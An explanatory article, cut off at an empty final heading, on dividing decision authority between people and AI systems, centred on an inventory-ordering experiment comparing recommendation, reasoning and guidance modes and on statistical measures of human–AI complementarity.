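# Decision authority in human–AI collaboration: recommendation, override and guidance, and their effect on performance

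## Ways to divide a decision between a person and an AI

In human–AI collaboration on decisions, a person and an AI system both contribute to the same decision, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether to grant a loan or how much stock to buy. One of them must have the final say in a given case, and the right to that final say is called *decision authority*. An organisation can leave this right with its staff, give it to the AI or divide it between them, and the same person and AI may perform better or worse depending on which it chooses.

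A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to respond to text with text, so it can read a sales history and a product description and produce a recommendation with reasons. An agent is an AI system, today often built on a language model, that takes a series of actions by itself towards a goal.

### Three modes, one shop

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with three ways of involving a person in a decision, and the three modes here are modelled on them. The experiment used a problem like that of a shop manager who must decide every Monday how many swimsuits to order. Some customers leave without buying if the manager orders too few, while leftovers take up space and tie up money. Deliveries can take weeks, and some never arrive. The manager knows what is on the shelf, what is on its way and what sold in earlier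 weeks.

In *recommendation mode*, the AI or algorithm proposes an answer without giving reasons, and the person decides. For example, a manager sees a suggested order of 120 on the ordering screen and can enter 120, 90 or nothing. No order goes to the supplier until she decides. The algorithm need not be modern. Baek and colleagues used a conventional stock formula, which estimates demand from past sales, sets a target stock level and calculates the order from that. Such a formula has no input for a coming heatwave or a missing delivery.

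In *reasoning mode*, the person sees the model's recommendation and its written reasons, called the *rationale*, then keeps, adjusts or overrides the recommendation. The manager might now see the figure 150 with a note that sales have risen three weeks in a row, the school holidays are about to start, and the last delivery is so late that it is probably lost. She can check these reasons against what she knows. If the supplier rang this morning to say that the late delivery is on the van, one of the reasons for 150 no longer holds.

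In *guidance mode*, an agent makes each decision itself, and a person occasionally gives it general instructions. For example, the agent orders stock every Monday. Every fourth week it pauses, and the manager can write an instruction such as "we close for repairs in August, so run the stock down". The agent takes the instruction into account in later orders, but it still chooses the quantities and places the orders itself.

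| Arrangement | What the manager sees | Who sets the order | When she can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full human control | Stock and sales figures | Manager | Every week |
| Recommendation mode | The same, plus a proposed number | Manager | Every week, before the order goes out |
| Reasoning mode | The same, plus a proposed number and a rationale | Manager | Every week, before the order goes out |
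| Guidance mode | What the agent has ordered so far | Agent | At scheduled pauses, through general instructions |
| Full automation | At most a record of past orders | Agent | Never, short of switching it off |

An *override* is a decision by the person that departs from what the AI recommended. The manager has the same powers, including override, in recommendation mode and reasoning mode. She sees only a number in recommendation mode, but she also sees the argument for it in reasoning mode. Guidance mode changes who decides what, and in this example it requires her attention 13 times a year instead of 52.

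### Between full control and full automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked arrangements like these on a ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places the levels of driving automation in the same tradition. The best-known later version of the scale is in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 4, it suggests one option. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the person. At level 10, it decides everything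 and ignores the person.

Recommendation mode is at level 4, since the manager gets one number and places the order herself. Reasoning mode is also at level 4, so a single scale shows little about what information the person has when deciding. Guidance mode is closest to level 7, although the scale has no level for standing instructions that shape future decisions.

The other half of the 2000 framework helps distinguish recommendation mode from reasoning mode. Parasuraman and colleagues split a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each with its own level of automation. Switching from recommendation mode to reasoning mode automates more of the analysis but not more of the choice. Switching to guidance mode automates the choice and the action too. They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".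 In guidance mode, for example, the shop manager's work changes to writing instructions for weeks whose sales figures she has not seen.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Guidance mode roughly matches the consultant level, where the agent leads the planning and the work while the user supplies preferences and general direction, and may be unable to take over or edit the result. However, an agent at the consultant level asks for advice when it needs it, whereas the shop's software pauses every fourth week regardless of need. At the approver level, the manager would hear from the agent only when it got stuck or needed her approval, such as for an unusually large order.

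Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require a very capable model to ask before every step, or let a less capable one run unattended on a simple task. Baek and colleagues similarly used the same model for both reasoning mode and guidance mode.

Researchers have studied some of these divisions much more than others. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after input from an algorithm. There is much less evidence on agents that act while a person guides them.

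### Formal and real authority

The table above shows who has the right to decide, which can differ from whose view prevails. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Its examples involve only people, such as shareholders who have little control over their board and top executives who rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

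Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must pick one project from several. All the projects look alike at first, and at least one is bad enough that nobody would want to choose blindly. Each of the two can spend effort to find out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *m* and the subordinate with probability *s*. A superior who has found out picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes. A superior who has not found out does best to accept the proposal, because the subordinate's favourite is worth something to her on average and a blind choice could be a disaster. If her own favourite brings a profit *B*, and the subordinate's favourite brings her a fraction *a* of that on average, she can expect

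*mB* + (1 − *m*)*s* · *aB* − the cost of her effort.

If the superior looks into one decision in five (*m* = 0.2) and the subordinate is informed nine times in ten (*s* = 0.9), the superior's judgement settles 20% of the decisions and the subordinate's settles 72% (0.8 × 0.9), although the superior has formal authority over all of them. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate in this way, including overload and urgency, which leave the superior little time to gather information.

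The shop manager in recommendation mode is in the superior's position. If she has 400 products to order before lunch, she will accept most of the numbers on the screen, and the formula will have real authority over the stock without any formal authority. A rationale might help her by giving her something to check in the little time she has, but it might also make her more willing to accept a wrong number. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a language model used in management can gain real authority once it supplies both the options and the framing of the trade-offs, even where managers keep formal sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that a person's approval has substance only if they can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and actually override the system.

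In guidance mode, the agent has formal authority over each order, and the manager's real authority depends on how the model turns an instruction such as "run the stock down" into a number. It can also depend on the company that trained the model. Park compared versions of an open-weight model from before and after alignment, the training by which a vendor steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave legitimate reasons to. This limit is unlikely to affect a swimsuit order, but it might affect a decision that trades cost against customers' safety.

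In Aghion and Tirole's 1997 theory, a superior has a reason to give formal authority to a subordinate, who has more incentive to gather information when nobody can overrule them. This part of the theory needs changing to fit AI, because an AI system does not need that incentive, although the people around it do. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who can give a decision to a worker or to an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants, but a worker who knows the AI will decide has little reason to learn about the options. When the worker's effort is valuable, the employer is more likely to leave the decision with the worker and to invest less in the AI's reliability.

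### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Final say is worth most when the person uses it selectively, and there are two ways to fail at that. *Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong. *Under-reliance* means rejecting the AI when it is right. With the names that Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, use for the four possible outcomes, the picture is this:

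| | Person follows the AI | Person overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct adherence | Detrimental override (under-reliance) |
| **AI is wrong** | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance) | Corrective override |

Counting how often people follow the AI does not distinguish these cells. Someone who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right nine times in ten will be right just as often without exercising any judgement. Mishra and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in an experiment on used-car prices. When they showed participants the separate assessments behind the AI's overall advice, participants followed both correct and incorrect advice more often.

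The table records only the final decision, so it treats a manager who had already settled on 120 the same as one who had planned to order 60 and switched to 120 after seeing the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 of them dealt with this problem by asking participants for an answer both before and after the advice. Researchers can then measure how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right reject bad advice.

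Order quantities are harder to classify because they can be more or less wrong. If the AI proposes 120, the manager orders 100 and customers want 70, both numbers were too high, but the override still helped. An override can also replace a bad number with a worse one. In guidance mode, the manager doesn't accept or reject individual orders, so the four cells do not apply directly. Over-reliance would then mean that the manager gives no guidance at a pause even though the agent has been getting things wrong for a month.

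### Three baselines

To judge whether the shop should have shared the decision at all, we need to compare the shared decisions with those of the person alone, the AI alone, and the better of the two, as well as counting the four cells. The better of the two is whichever does better over the whole run of decisions, since the owner could pick that one and rely on it every week.

An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss in their 2024 paper shows why the choice of baseline matters. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with advice from an AI, which was right 73% of the time on its own. The advice made people 14 points more accurate, but they still did 4 points worse than the AI alone. In a bird identification task with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people scored 81% alone and 90% with advice. Only this second result shows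 *complementarity*, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

Most studies don't report the AI-only score needed to distinguish the two situations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. Only 171 of the comparisons also included a score for the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone by about a third of a standard deviation. The 171 may not be typical of the rest, but without the AI-only score, a study like the fake-review one would look like a success.

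The person working alone is the most important baseline in practice when law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine. The AI's solo score is still useful because it shows how much accuracy, if any, the organisation gives up by keeping a person in charge.

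## An experiment that compared the three modes on one task

In February 2026, Baek and colleagues compared the three modes by having people play the same ordering game in each. They also tested how an ordering formula and a language model perform when nobody corrects them, using 1,320 cases of the game that they named InventoryBench.

### The ordering game

The player manages the stock of one product and has the same information as the shop manager. Each week, the player places an order, any delivery due that week arrives, and customers buy from the available stock. When a customer finds the shelf empty, inventory researchers call this a *lost sale*. Unsold units stay on the shelf for the next week.

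Each unit sold earns a profit *p*, and each unit left over at the end of the week costs *h* to store, so

weekly profit = *p* × units sold − *h* × units left over.

Suppose *p* is $4 and *h* is $1. A shop with 120 swimsuits and 100 customers sells 100, stores 20 and earns $380. With only 80 swimsuits, it sells them all and earns $320. Stocking exactly 100 would earn $400, so having 20 too many costs the shop $20 and having 20 too few costs it $80. At these prices, the shop earns more on average by stocking somewhat more than the expected demand.

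The *lead time* is the time between placing an order and receiving it. With a long lead time, the player has to guess demand further ahead and keep track of several orders at once. In the hardest version of the game, some orders never arrive, and the player isn't told which ones.

To compare products that sell in different quantities, Baek and colleagues divided the total profit by the profit from serving every customer with nothing ever left over. They counted an overall loss as zero. The shop that earned $380 out of a possible $400 would score 0.95. On InventoryBench's *Leaderboard*, a score of 1.0 represents perfect knowledge of future demand and unlimited supply, which no shop has. In *SabreAgent*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated that a planner who knows all future demand and deliveries, but still has to wait for orders and loses some of them, could average at most 0.866 over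 the whole collection and about 0.69 in the cases with lost orders. Scores of around 0.5 are therefore closer to the best achievable than a comparison with 1.0 suggests.

### The formula and the model

The formula gives a target for the total stock, both on the shelf and on its way, and the order is the number needed to reach that target. Suppose weekly demand has averaged 100 swimsuits, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much demand varies) of 42, and deliveries take one week. The target has to cover this week and the next, so the expected demand is 200 swimsuits.

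It then adds a safety margin, which depends on *p*/(*p* + *h*). With a profit of $4 and a storage cost of $1, this ratio is 0.8, so the shop should aim to have enough stock 80% of the time. If demand follows a normal distribution, this requires stock 0.84 standard deviations above average demand. The standard deviation over two weeks is √2 × 42, or about 59, so the margin is 50 and the target is 250.

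If there are 50 swimsuits on the shelf and 100 on their way, the formula gives an order of 250 − 50 − 100 = 100. It also caps the size of each order, but the cap in this example is 169, so it doesn't affect the result.

Now suppose the supplier has lost the 100 swimsuits that were on their way. The formula still counts them, so it still orders 100. A manager who notices the loss knows the shop has only 50 and orders 200 to reach the same target. The formula goes on counting the missing swimsuits in later weeks. Once the lost orders add up to 250, it stops ordering.

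Baek and colleagues passed the formula's number to a language model, which could accept or change it. They report their main results for Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models. Their instructions explained the game, the formula and its weaknesses. For example, the formula relies on the promised lead time even if deliveries keep arriving late, and it gives old sales the same weight as recent ones. The model also received the date and a description of the product, neither of which the formula can use. Each week, the model wrote out its reasoning and chose a quantity. It carried over only short notes it could save about lasting changes, such as a rise in average demand.

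In one of the cases without people, the model improved on the formula's recommendation. After ten weeks, 936 units of a strap top were supposedly on their way, so the formula recommended ordering nothing. The model worked out that several shipments were at least four weeks old and would never arrive, so it counted only 390 units and ordered 210 more.

The model could also treat random variation as a pattern. In one case, average demand stayed at about 100 units throughout, but customers wanted 122, 121 and 145 units in three successive weeks. The model inferred that the average had risen to 130 or more. Over the next five weeks, customers wanted 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63 units.

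### How the classroom experiment worked

Sixty-nine people took part in a classroom, voluntarily and anonymously, with no effect on their grades. Baek and colleagues registered their hypotheses beforehand. They asked each participant to play three games, each with a different product and a different, randomly assigned mode. One person might order swimsuits in guidance mode, blazers in recommendation mode and trousers in reasoning mode. Some people did not finish all three games, for lack of time or other reasons, so 187 of a possible 207 games were completed.

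Swimsuits arrived in the same week they were ordered, and blazers arrived a week later. Each order of trousers had a 75% chance of arriving after a week and a 25% chance of never arriving.

In recommendation mode, participants saw the formula's number. In reasoning mode, they saw both the formula's number and the model's, along with the model's rationale. Baek and colleagues also had the model revise its proposal if the participant gave it feedback. In guidance mode, the game paused every four weeks, and participants chose whether to write an instruction.

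For comparison, Baek and colleagues ran the same three games without people. They ran the formula once per product, because it always gives the same answer, and the model 100 times per product, because its answers vary. The model still received the formula's number.

### The scores

| Arrangement | Who set the order | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | Formula | 0.376 |
| Guidance mode | Model | 0.464 |
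| Recommendation mode | Person | 0.466 |
| Formula and model, no person | Model | 0.482 |
| Reasoning mode | Person | 0.534 |

If a perfect score were worth $10,000, these averages would be worth $5,340 in reasoning mode, $4,660 in recommendation mode and $4,640 in guidance mode.

Because some people are better at the game than others and some products are harder, Baek and colleagues also ran a regression that compares each person's scores across modes and adjusts for the difficulty of each product. Scores were 0.0675 higher in reasoning mode than in recommendation mode, with a standard error of 0.0185. If there were no real difference between the modes, the probability of an advantage at least this large would be 0.00025 (the one-sided p-value). The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.10, so the evidence that people did better in reasoning mode is much firmer than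 the evidence of how much better they did.

Guidance mode scored 0.0722 lower than reasoning mode, with a standard error of 0.0177 and a two-sided p-value of 0.00012. Based on the two estimates, guidance mode scored 0.005 lower than recommendation mode. This difference is far smaller than either standard error, so the two modes effectively tied.

Baek and colleagues then tested whether adding a person helped. People in recommendation mode scored 0.090 more than the formula alone (p = 0.0098). People in reasoning mode scored 0.052 more than the model without a person (p = 0.000009). The gain from reasoning mode over the better of recommendation mode and the model without a person was 0.050, or about 10%. Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the product, gained from working with the model.

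### What people noticed

Baek and colleagues measured how far people's orders differed from the model's recommendation each week in reasoning mode, and collected the instructions that people wrote in guidance mode. Both records show what the participants were reacting to, and the same three concerns appear in each.

The first was sudden changes in demand. In reasoning mode, orders often differed most from the model's number just after demand jumped. In guidance mode, one participant wrote of the swimsuits, "As demand has shifted to a low level, reduce the inventory target."

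People also noticed lost orders. In the later weeks of the trousers game, participants in reasoning mode kept ordering more than the model recommended. The model sometimes missed a lost order and followed the formula, even though its instructions included a warning that the formula cannot detect such losses. Participants in guidance mode saw the same problem. One told the model to "ignore the in-transit inventory", and another wrote, "be very aggressive since very few orders are arriving".

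People took the seasons into account for the blazers. In reasoning mode, they ordered less than the model recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. One instruction in guidance mode was, "Be conservative for summer, but don't understock in autumn."

The model can reason about these things too, and it does so in the cases without people. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the model contribute the same kind of judgement but make partly different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's errors. This fits the scores, but the records show average differences and selected messages, so we can't tell from them which overrides improved performance. A large order after a jump in demand might be a good response to a lasting change, or it might repeat the model's mistake of seeing a trend in a few busy weeks.

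The messages also show that at least some participants in guidance mode understood what was going wrong, so a lack of understanding is a less likely explanation for that mode's weak result. The trouble may have come later, when the model had to turn their words into quantities. For example, "Be very aggressive" could mean ordering 150 pairs of trousers or 400. In reasoning mode, a participant who had noticed the same losses could type the number.

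Timing may have mattered as well. A quarter of all trouser orders disappeared, and if one went missing just after a pause, a participant in guidance mode had to wait for the next pause to warn the model. Baek and colleagues did not vary the time between pauses, so we don't know how much of the difference comes from the delay and how much from the wording.

### What the comparison leaves open

People in reasoning mode had a better recommendation to start with, so their gain may not have come from seeing the model's reasons. The model scored 0.482 on its own, while the formula scored 0.376. If everyone had copied the best number on their screen and ignored the rationale, reasoning mode would still have scored 0.106 higher.

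Participants in reasoning mode also saw two numbers instead of one, and a large gap between them could be a warning. If the formula recommends nothing and the model recommends 210, something unusual has probably happened. Participants in this mode could also send feedback and get a revised proposal, which the other modes didn't allow.

The experiment had no group that saw the model's number without its rationale. The results therefore support the combination of a better recommendation, a rationale and a person with the final say, but they do not show how much the rationale contributed.

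People in reasoning mode beat the model by 0.052, so they did not all simply copy it. People improved on the formula by more, 0.090. The gain over the model may be smaller because the model had already corrected some of the formula's mistakes, leaving people less to fix, or because the rationale persuaded some people to accept a number they should have changed. The average scores are consistent with either explanation.

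The comparison between reasoning mode and guidance mode is more even, because both used the same model and gave it the formula's number. But the 0.072 gap between them doesn't measure the effect of decision authority alone. People in reasoning mode had the final say, could act every week and entered exact quantities, while people in guidance mode had none of these powers. An experiment could separate their effects, for example by letting people enter an exact quantity every fourth week while the model handled the other three.

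Guidance mode also scored 0.018 below the model without a person. Baek and colleagues do not report a test of this difference. They tested only recommendation mode against the formula and reasoning mode against the model. The participants' advice may have made the model worse, but the gap is about as large as one standard error in the comparisons between modes, so it could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives no sign that guidance improved the model's results.

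Guidance mode did about as well as recommendation mode and takes far less staff attention. But the model did at least as well working alone, so a manager would need a reason other than saving staff time to prefer guidance over full automation, such as keeping a regular check on what the agent is doing.

Every group also had some form of computer advice, so the experiment did not measure performance under full human control. Baek and colleagues used recommendation mode to represent people working alone, because many companies already give their staff a number calculated by a formula.

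The experiment also covered only three products in one classroom, which is a small sample of ordering decisions. A buyer who has stocked blazers for ten years might make better overrides than the participants did.

### The formula and the model without people

InventoryBench covers far more situations than the classroom games, but no people took part in it. Of its 1,320 cases, 720 use artificial demand built from ten patterns, such as a steady rise, a sudden fall or a temporary spike. The other 600 use the 2019 sales of 200 products from the clothing retailer H&M. Deliveries are immediate, take four weeks or follow a random schedule in which an order is equally likely to arrive after one, two or three weeks or never. At the start of each case, the formula or model has only five earlier weeks of demand data.

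Baek and colleagues tested four ways of dividing the work between the formula and the model. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash, which are averages of the case results that Liu and colleagues recalculated.

| Division of work | Reliable deliveries | Deliveries that can go missing | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.590 | 0.154 | 0.445 |
| Model alone | 0.565 | 0.353 | 0.495 |
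| Model forecasts demand, formula sets the order | 0.631 | 0.241 | 0.501 |
| Formula proposes, model sets the order | 0.615 | 0.385 | 0.538 |

The last row describes the arrangement that Baek and colleagues used as the "no person" baseline in the classroom. On the three classroom products, the model without a person scored 0.482, while reasoning mode scored 0.534. The last row's benchmark score of 0.538 comes from different cases, so its closeness to 0.534 does not show that the person added nothing.

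When deliveries were reliable, it was best to have the model forecast demand and the formula calculate the order. When orders could go missing, the formula's calculation was wrong however good the forecast was, and it was better to let the model set the order. The same could be true of a person's final say, which is likely to be most useful in situations the recommendation was not designed for.

The formula also took costs into account better than the model did. A shop should run out fairly often when a sale earns only as much as it costs to store a unit for a week, and almost never when a sale earns 19 times as much. As the ratio of earnings to storage cost rose from 1 to 19, the share of weeks with stock left over rose from 47% to 60% for the formula, and from 67% to 74% for the model that received the formula's number. The model tended to overstock even when storage was expensive, an error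 a manager could look for in reasoning mode.

The choice of model also mattered. When OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini replaced Gemini 3 Flash, the arrangement in which the formula proposes and the model decides scored 0.461 overall. It scored only about 0.17 when deliveries could go missing, barely more than the formula alone. In a classroom experiment with this model, people might have had many more lost orders to catch.

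### Better formulas and newer models

Baek and colleagues warn that their ranking of reasoning mode and guidance mode depends on the technology. They say that stronger models, better ways of turning a person's intentions into actions, or more frequent and structured guidance could narrow the gap or even reverse the ranking. Later work on ordering games, which did not involve human players, gives some idea of how much improvement is possible.

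A better formula would change the starting point. Liu and colleagues at the online retailer JD.com scored 0.631 on InventoryBench with a program that doesn't call a language model while running. They had used a model beforehand to estimate how demand for each product varies over the year and to suggest ordering rules, which they then tested on separate cases. Without these additions, the program still scored 0.618, compared with 0.538 for the best method that Baek and colleagues had tested.

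Part of the improvement comes from treating lost sales more carefully. In the swimsuit example, the shop has 50 swimsuits after the supplier loses the delivery. If 100 customers come this week, 50 leave without buying, and next week's delivery does not have to make up for them. The original formula adds stock for them anyway, so reaching its target takes an order of 200. A formula that accounts for the lost sales would order about 135. A manager who spots the missing delivery and orders 200 therefore corrects for the delivery but still orders too much because of the lost sales.

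The program also estimates how often orders go missing and chooses its ordering rule by simulating future demand and deliveries. In the cases with missing orders, it scored about 0.49, compared with 0.154 for the original formula. Classroom participants gained part of their advantage by catching this kind of problem, so they would probably have had less to add to a program like this one.

The same may be true of a language model. Liu and colleagues let the model they had used beforehand adjust the program's orders every week in a sample of 124 cases. In most types of case, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The adjustments raised the score by 0.010 for real products whose orders could go missing and lowered it by 0.030 for real products with a four-week delivery time. When the recommendation is already good, a model has less room to improve it, and more of the model's changes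 may be mistakes.

Newer language models might notice more of the problems that people caught in the classroom, but they would also have to act on them. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 on a 26-week game about an electronics importer. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a failing supplier or a congested port, from noisy weekly reports. Each week, they wrote down what they thought was happening and placed an order.

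All four models were good at diagnosis, naming between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week of the start. Their orders were much less consistent. They scored from 0.62 down to −0.23 on a scale where 0 is a simple ordering rule that ignores the warning signs and 1 is a program that calculates the probability of each problem from the same reports. Two of the four did worse than the simple rule. Sometimes the models ordered too little or too late, and sometimes they spent more on protection than the problem would have cost them. Air freight, for example, cost $15 a unit, compared with $4 by sea.

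In guidance mode, a stronger model may therefore detect that orders are going missing and still place poor orders. In reasoning mode, a manager could accept a bad quantity because the rationale diagnoses the problem accurately. To catch the error, the manager would have to check both that the reasons are true and that the quantity follows from them.

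## How to tell whether sharing the decision helped

In the ordering game, people in reasoning mode scored higher on average than people who saw only the formula's number, and higher than the model alone. This result favors reasoning mode for a shop that cares only about its average profit, but it doesn't show whether any individual manager did better with the model than the manager and the model would each have done alone.

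### The gain for a group

For a group, Baek and colleagues define the complementarity effect, or CE, as

CE = average score with the AI − the larger of (average score alone, the AI's score alone).

Suppose a shop's managers average 0.50 alone and 0.53 with the AI's help, while the AI alone scores 0.48. CE is then 0.53 − 0.50 = 0.03. If the AI scored 0.57 alone, CE would be 0.53 − 0.57 = −0.04, and the shop would earn more by leaving the orders to the AI, even though the AI's help still improves the managers' results.

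A shop can get the three scores from a randomised experiment. Vaccaro recommends this in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, because organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

A positive CE can be misleading. Suppose an AI scores 0.5 and a shop has two managers, one who scores lower than the AI and one who scores higher. The weaker manager copies the AI, and the stronger one ignores it.

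| | Score alone | Score with the AI | Better of own score and the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker manager | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stronger manager | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

CE is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05, but neither manager scored higher with the AI than the better of their own solo score and the AI's. The AI replaced the weaker manager's judgement and had no effect on the stronger manager's. The shop still gains if it doesn't know in advance which manager is stronger. If it does know, it can get the same 0.55 by giving the weaker manager's orders to the AI and letting the stronger manager decide without it.

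### The gain for one person

The individual version of the measure compares each person with their own benchmark, which is the larger of their score alone and the AI's score:

CE for person *i* = person *i*'s score with the AI − the larger of (person *i*'s score alone, the AI's score alone).

Both managers in the example have an individual CE of zero. The average individual CE can never exceed the group's CE, because choosing the better of the two scores separately for each person gives an average baseline at least as high as choosing once for the whole group.

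Nobody can observe a person's scores with and without the AI under the same conditions. A participant who has already ordered swimsuits for a season knows how demand turned out, so a second attempt with the AI would not be a fair comparison. Participants therefore had a different product in each mode. Researchers studying single decisions often ask for an answer before and after the advice, but that doesn't work here because an early order changes how much stock the participant has in every later week.

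Statisticians have the same problem with medical treatments, since a patient cannot both take a drug and go without it. The average effect can hide how many people benefit. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla (2022), in *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment*, give an example in which a few very large gains make the average effect positive even though only 49.75% of people benefit.

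### A minimum share of people who gained

Baek and colleagues can calculate a minimum for the share of people who gained from playing with the model, using only the scores of people who played with it and the scores of different people who played without it.

Pick any score *t*. If a person's benchmark is *t* or lower and their score with the AI is above *t*, that person must have gained. Let *F*ₐ(*t*) be the share of people whose benchmark is *t* or lower, and let *F*ᵦ(*t*) be the share whose score with the AI is *t* or lower. A share *F*ₐ(*t*) of people then meets the first condition, and a share 1 − *F*ᵦ(*t*) meets the second. If the two shares add up to more than 1, some people must meet both conditions. The overlap is at least

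*F*ₐ(*t*) + (1 − *F*ᵦ(*t*)) − 1 = *F*ₐ(*t*) − *F*ᵦ(*t*).

This is true for every *t*, so we can try them all and keep the largest result:

share of people who gained ≥ the largest value of *F*ₐ(*t*) − *F*ᵦ(*t*).

Suppose an AI scores 0.50 alone. Ten people play without it and score 0.30, 0.38, 0.42, 0.45, 0.47, 0.49, 0.53, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.65. The first six did worse than the AI, so their benchmark is 0.50. The other four did better, so each one's benchmark is their own score. Ten similar people play with the AI and score 0.44, 0.48, 0.50, 0.54, 0.55, 0.57, 0.58, 0.61, 0.64 and 0.66.

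| *t* | Benchmark is *t* or lower | Score with the AI is *t* or lower | Minimum share who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.53 | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.56 | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 90% | 70% | 20% |

Seventy percent of people have a benchmark of 0.53 or lower, and 70% score above 0.53 with the AI. If the two groups of ten represent the same population, at least 40% of people must fit both descriptions, because the percentages add up to 140%. Those people gained.

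The true share could be higher, because these numbers are consistent with four to seven people in ten gaining, depending on which benchmark belongs with which score. Baek and colleagues prove that no higher minimum is possible without further assumptions. They also give a minimum for the share of people who gain more than some amount *δ*, obtained by replacing *F*ᵦ(*t*) with *F*ᵦ(*t* + *δ*).

The inequality predates its use by Baek and colleagues, who apply it to a benchmark that includes the AI's score. Fan and Park (2009), in *Partial identification of the distribution of treatment effects and its confidence sets*, use it for treatments in general and credit it to a 1990 paper by Williamson and Downs.

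The average individual gain is easier to find, because it doesn't depend on who is paired with whom. In the example, the scores with the AI average 0.557 and the benchmarks average 0.534, so the average gain is 0.023.

### The gains in the ordering game

The gain of about 0.050 from reasoning mode is the group's CE (0.0496, p = 0.0001). Baek and colleagues calculated the comparison score of 0.484 by taking the better score of recommendation mode and the model alone for each product, then averaging over the three products.

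They also estimated the gain for each product separately. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Product | Average individual gain | Minimum share who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Swimsuits | 0.048 (0.004 to 0.091) | 60.5% (36.0% to 80.5%) |
| Blazers | −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.009) | 30.2% (12.0% to 58.0%) |
| Trousers | 0.022 (−0.034 to 0.074) | 35.9% (15.6% to 66.0%) |

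The three average gains have a mean of about 0.019, compared with the CE of 0.050. The remaining 0.030 is what the shop would have gained if everyone had matched the better of their own score and the model's, like the two managers in the earlier example. Judging from the width of the intervals, the 0.019 has a standard error of about 0.012, so the true value could plausibly be zero. The estimate may also be a little too low, because a person's score in one game includes some luck, and taking the better of two scores keeps more of the good luck than the bad, which raises the benchmark.

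For blazers, the average gain is slightly negative, even though an estimated minimum of 30% of people gained. This can happen if other people's losses outweighed those gains. The model was hard to beat on this product, and 70% of people in recommendation mode scored no higher than the model's average.

Baek and colleagues conclude that the group's gain did not come only from weaker players copying the model and stronger players ignoring it. The evidence is good for swimsuits, where both the average gain and the minimum share are clearly above zero. It is weaker for the other two products because the estimated minimum shares are probably too high.

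One reason is that the groups were small. The 187 games were spread over three products and three modes, so each group had about 21 people. The method finds the largest gap between two sets of scores, and in small groups some of that gap is due to chance. Fan and Park (2009) showed that this makes the estimated minimum too high on average. With 21 people in each group, the largest gap can average as much as 17 percentage points even when the groups do not really differ.

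The intervals may not fully account for this. Baek and colleagues calculated them with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing participants. Fan and Park (2010), in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, warn that the standard bootstrap can fail for this kind of estimate. A larger experiment would help, but Ruiz and Madrid Padilla's margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people.

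Luck in the model's answers also affects the share of participants who appear to gain. Baek and colleagues treat the model's score as a fixed number, but its answers vary from game to game. A participant who copied every recommendation could beat the model's average in a lucky game and count as having gained. Suppose everyone ordering blazers in reasoning mode had copied every recommendation, and half of them had finished above the model's average. The method would still have given a minimum of at least 70% − 50% = 20%, although nobody had done better with the model's help than the model could do alone. This kind of luck cancels out in the average gain, so the average is a useful check on the share.

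In all these calculations, people working "alone" were in recommendation mode, so they already had the formula's number. If they would have scored lower without it, CE would hardly change, because the model's score was usually the higher of the two baselines. But the formula may have misled some people, especially about trousers, where it kept counting lost orders. If people would have scored higher without it, the true CE could be smaller.

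### Results from other experiments

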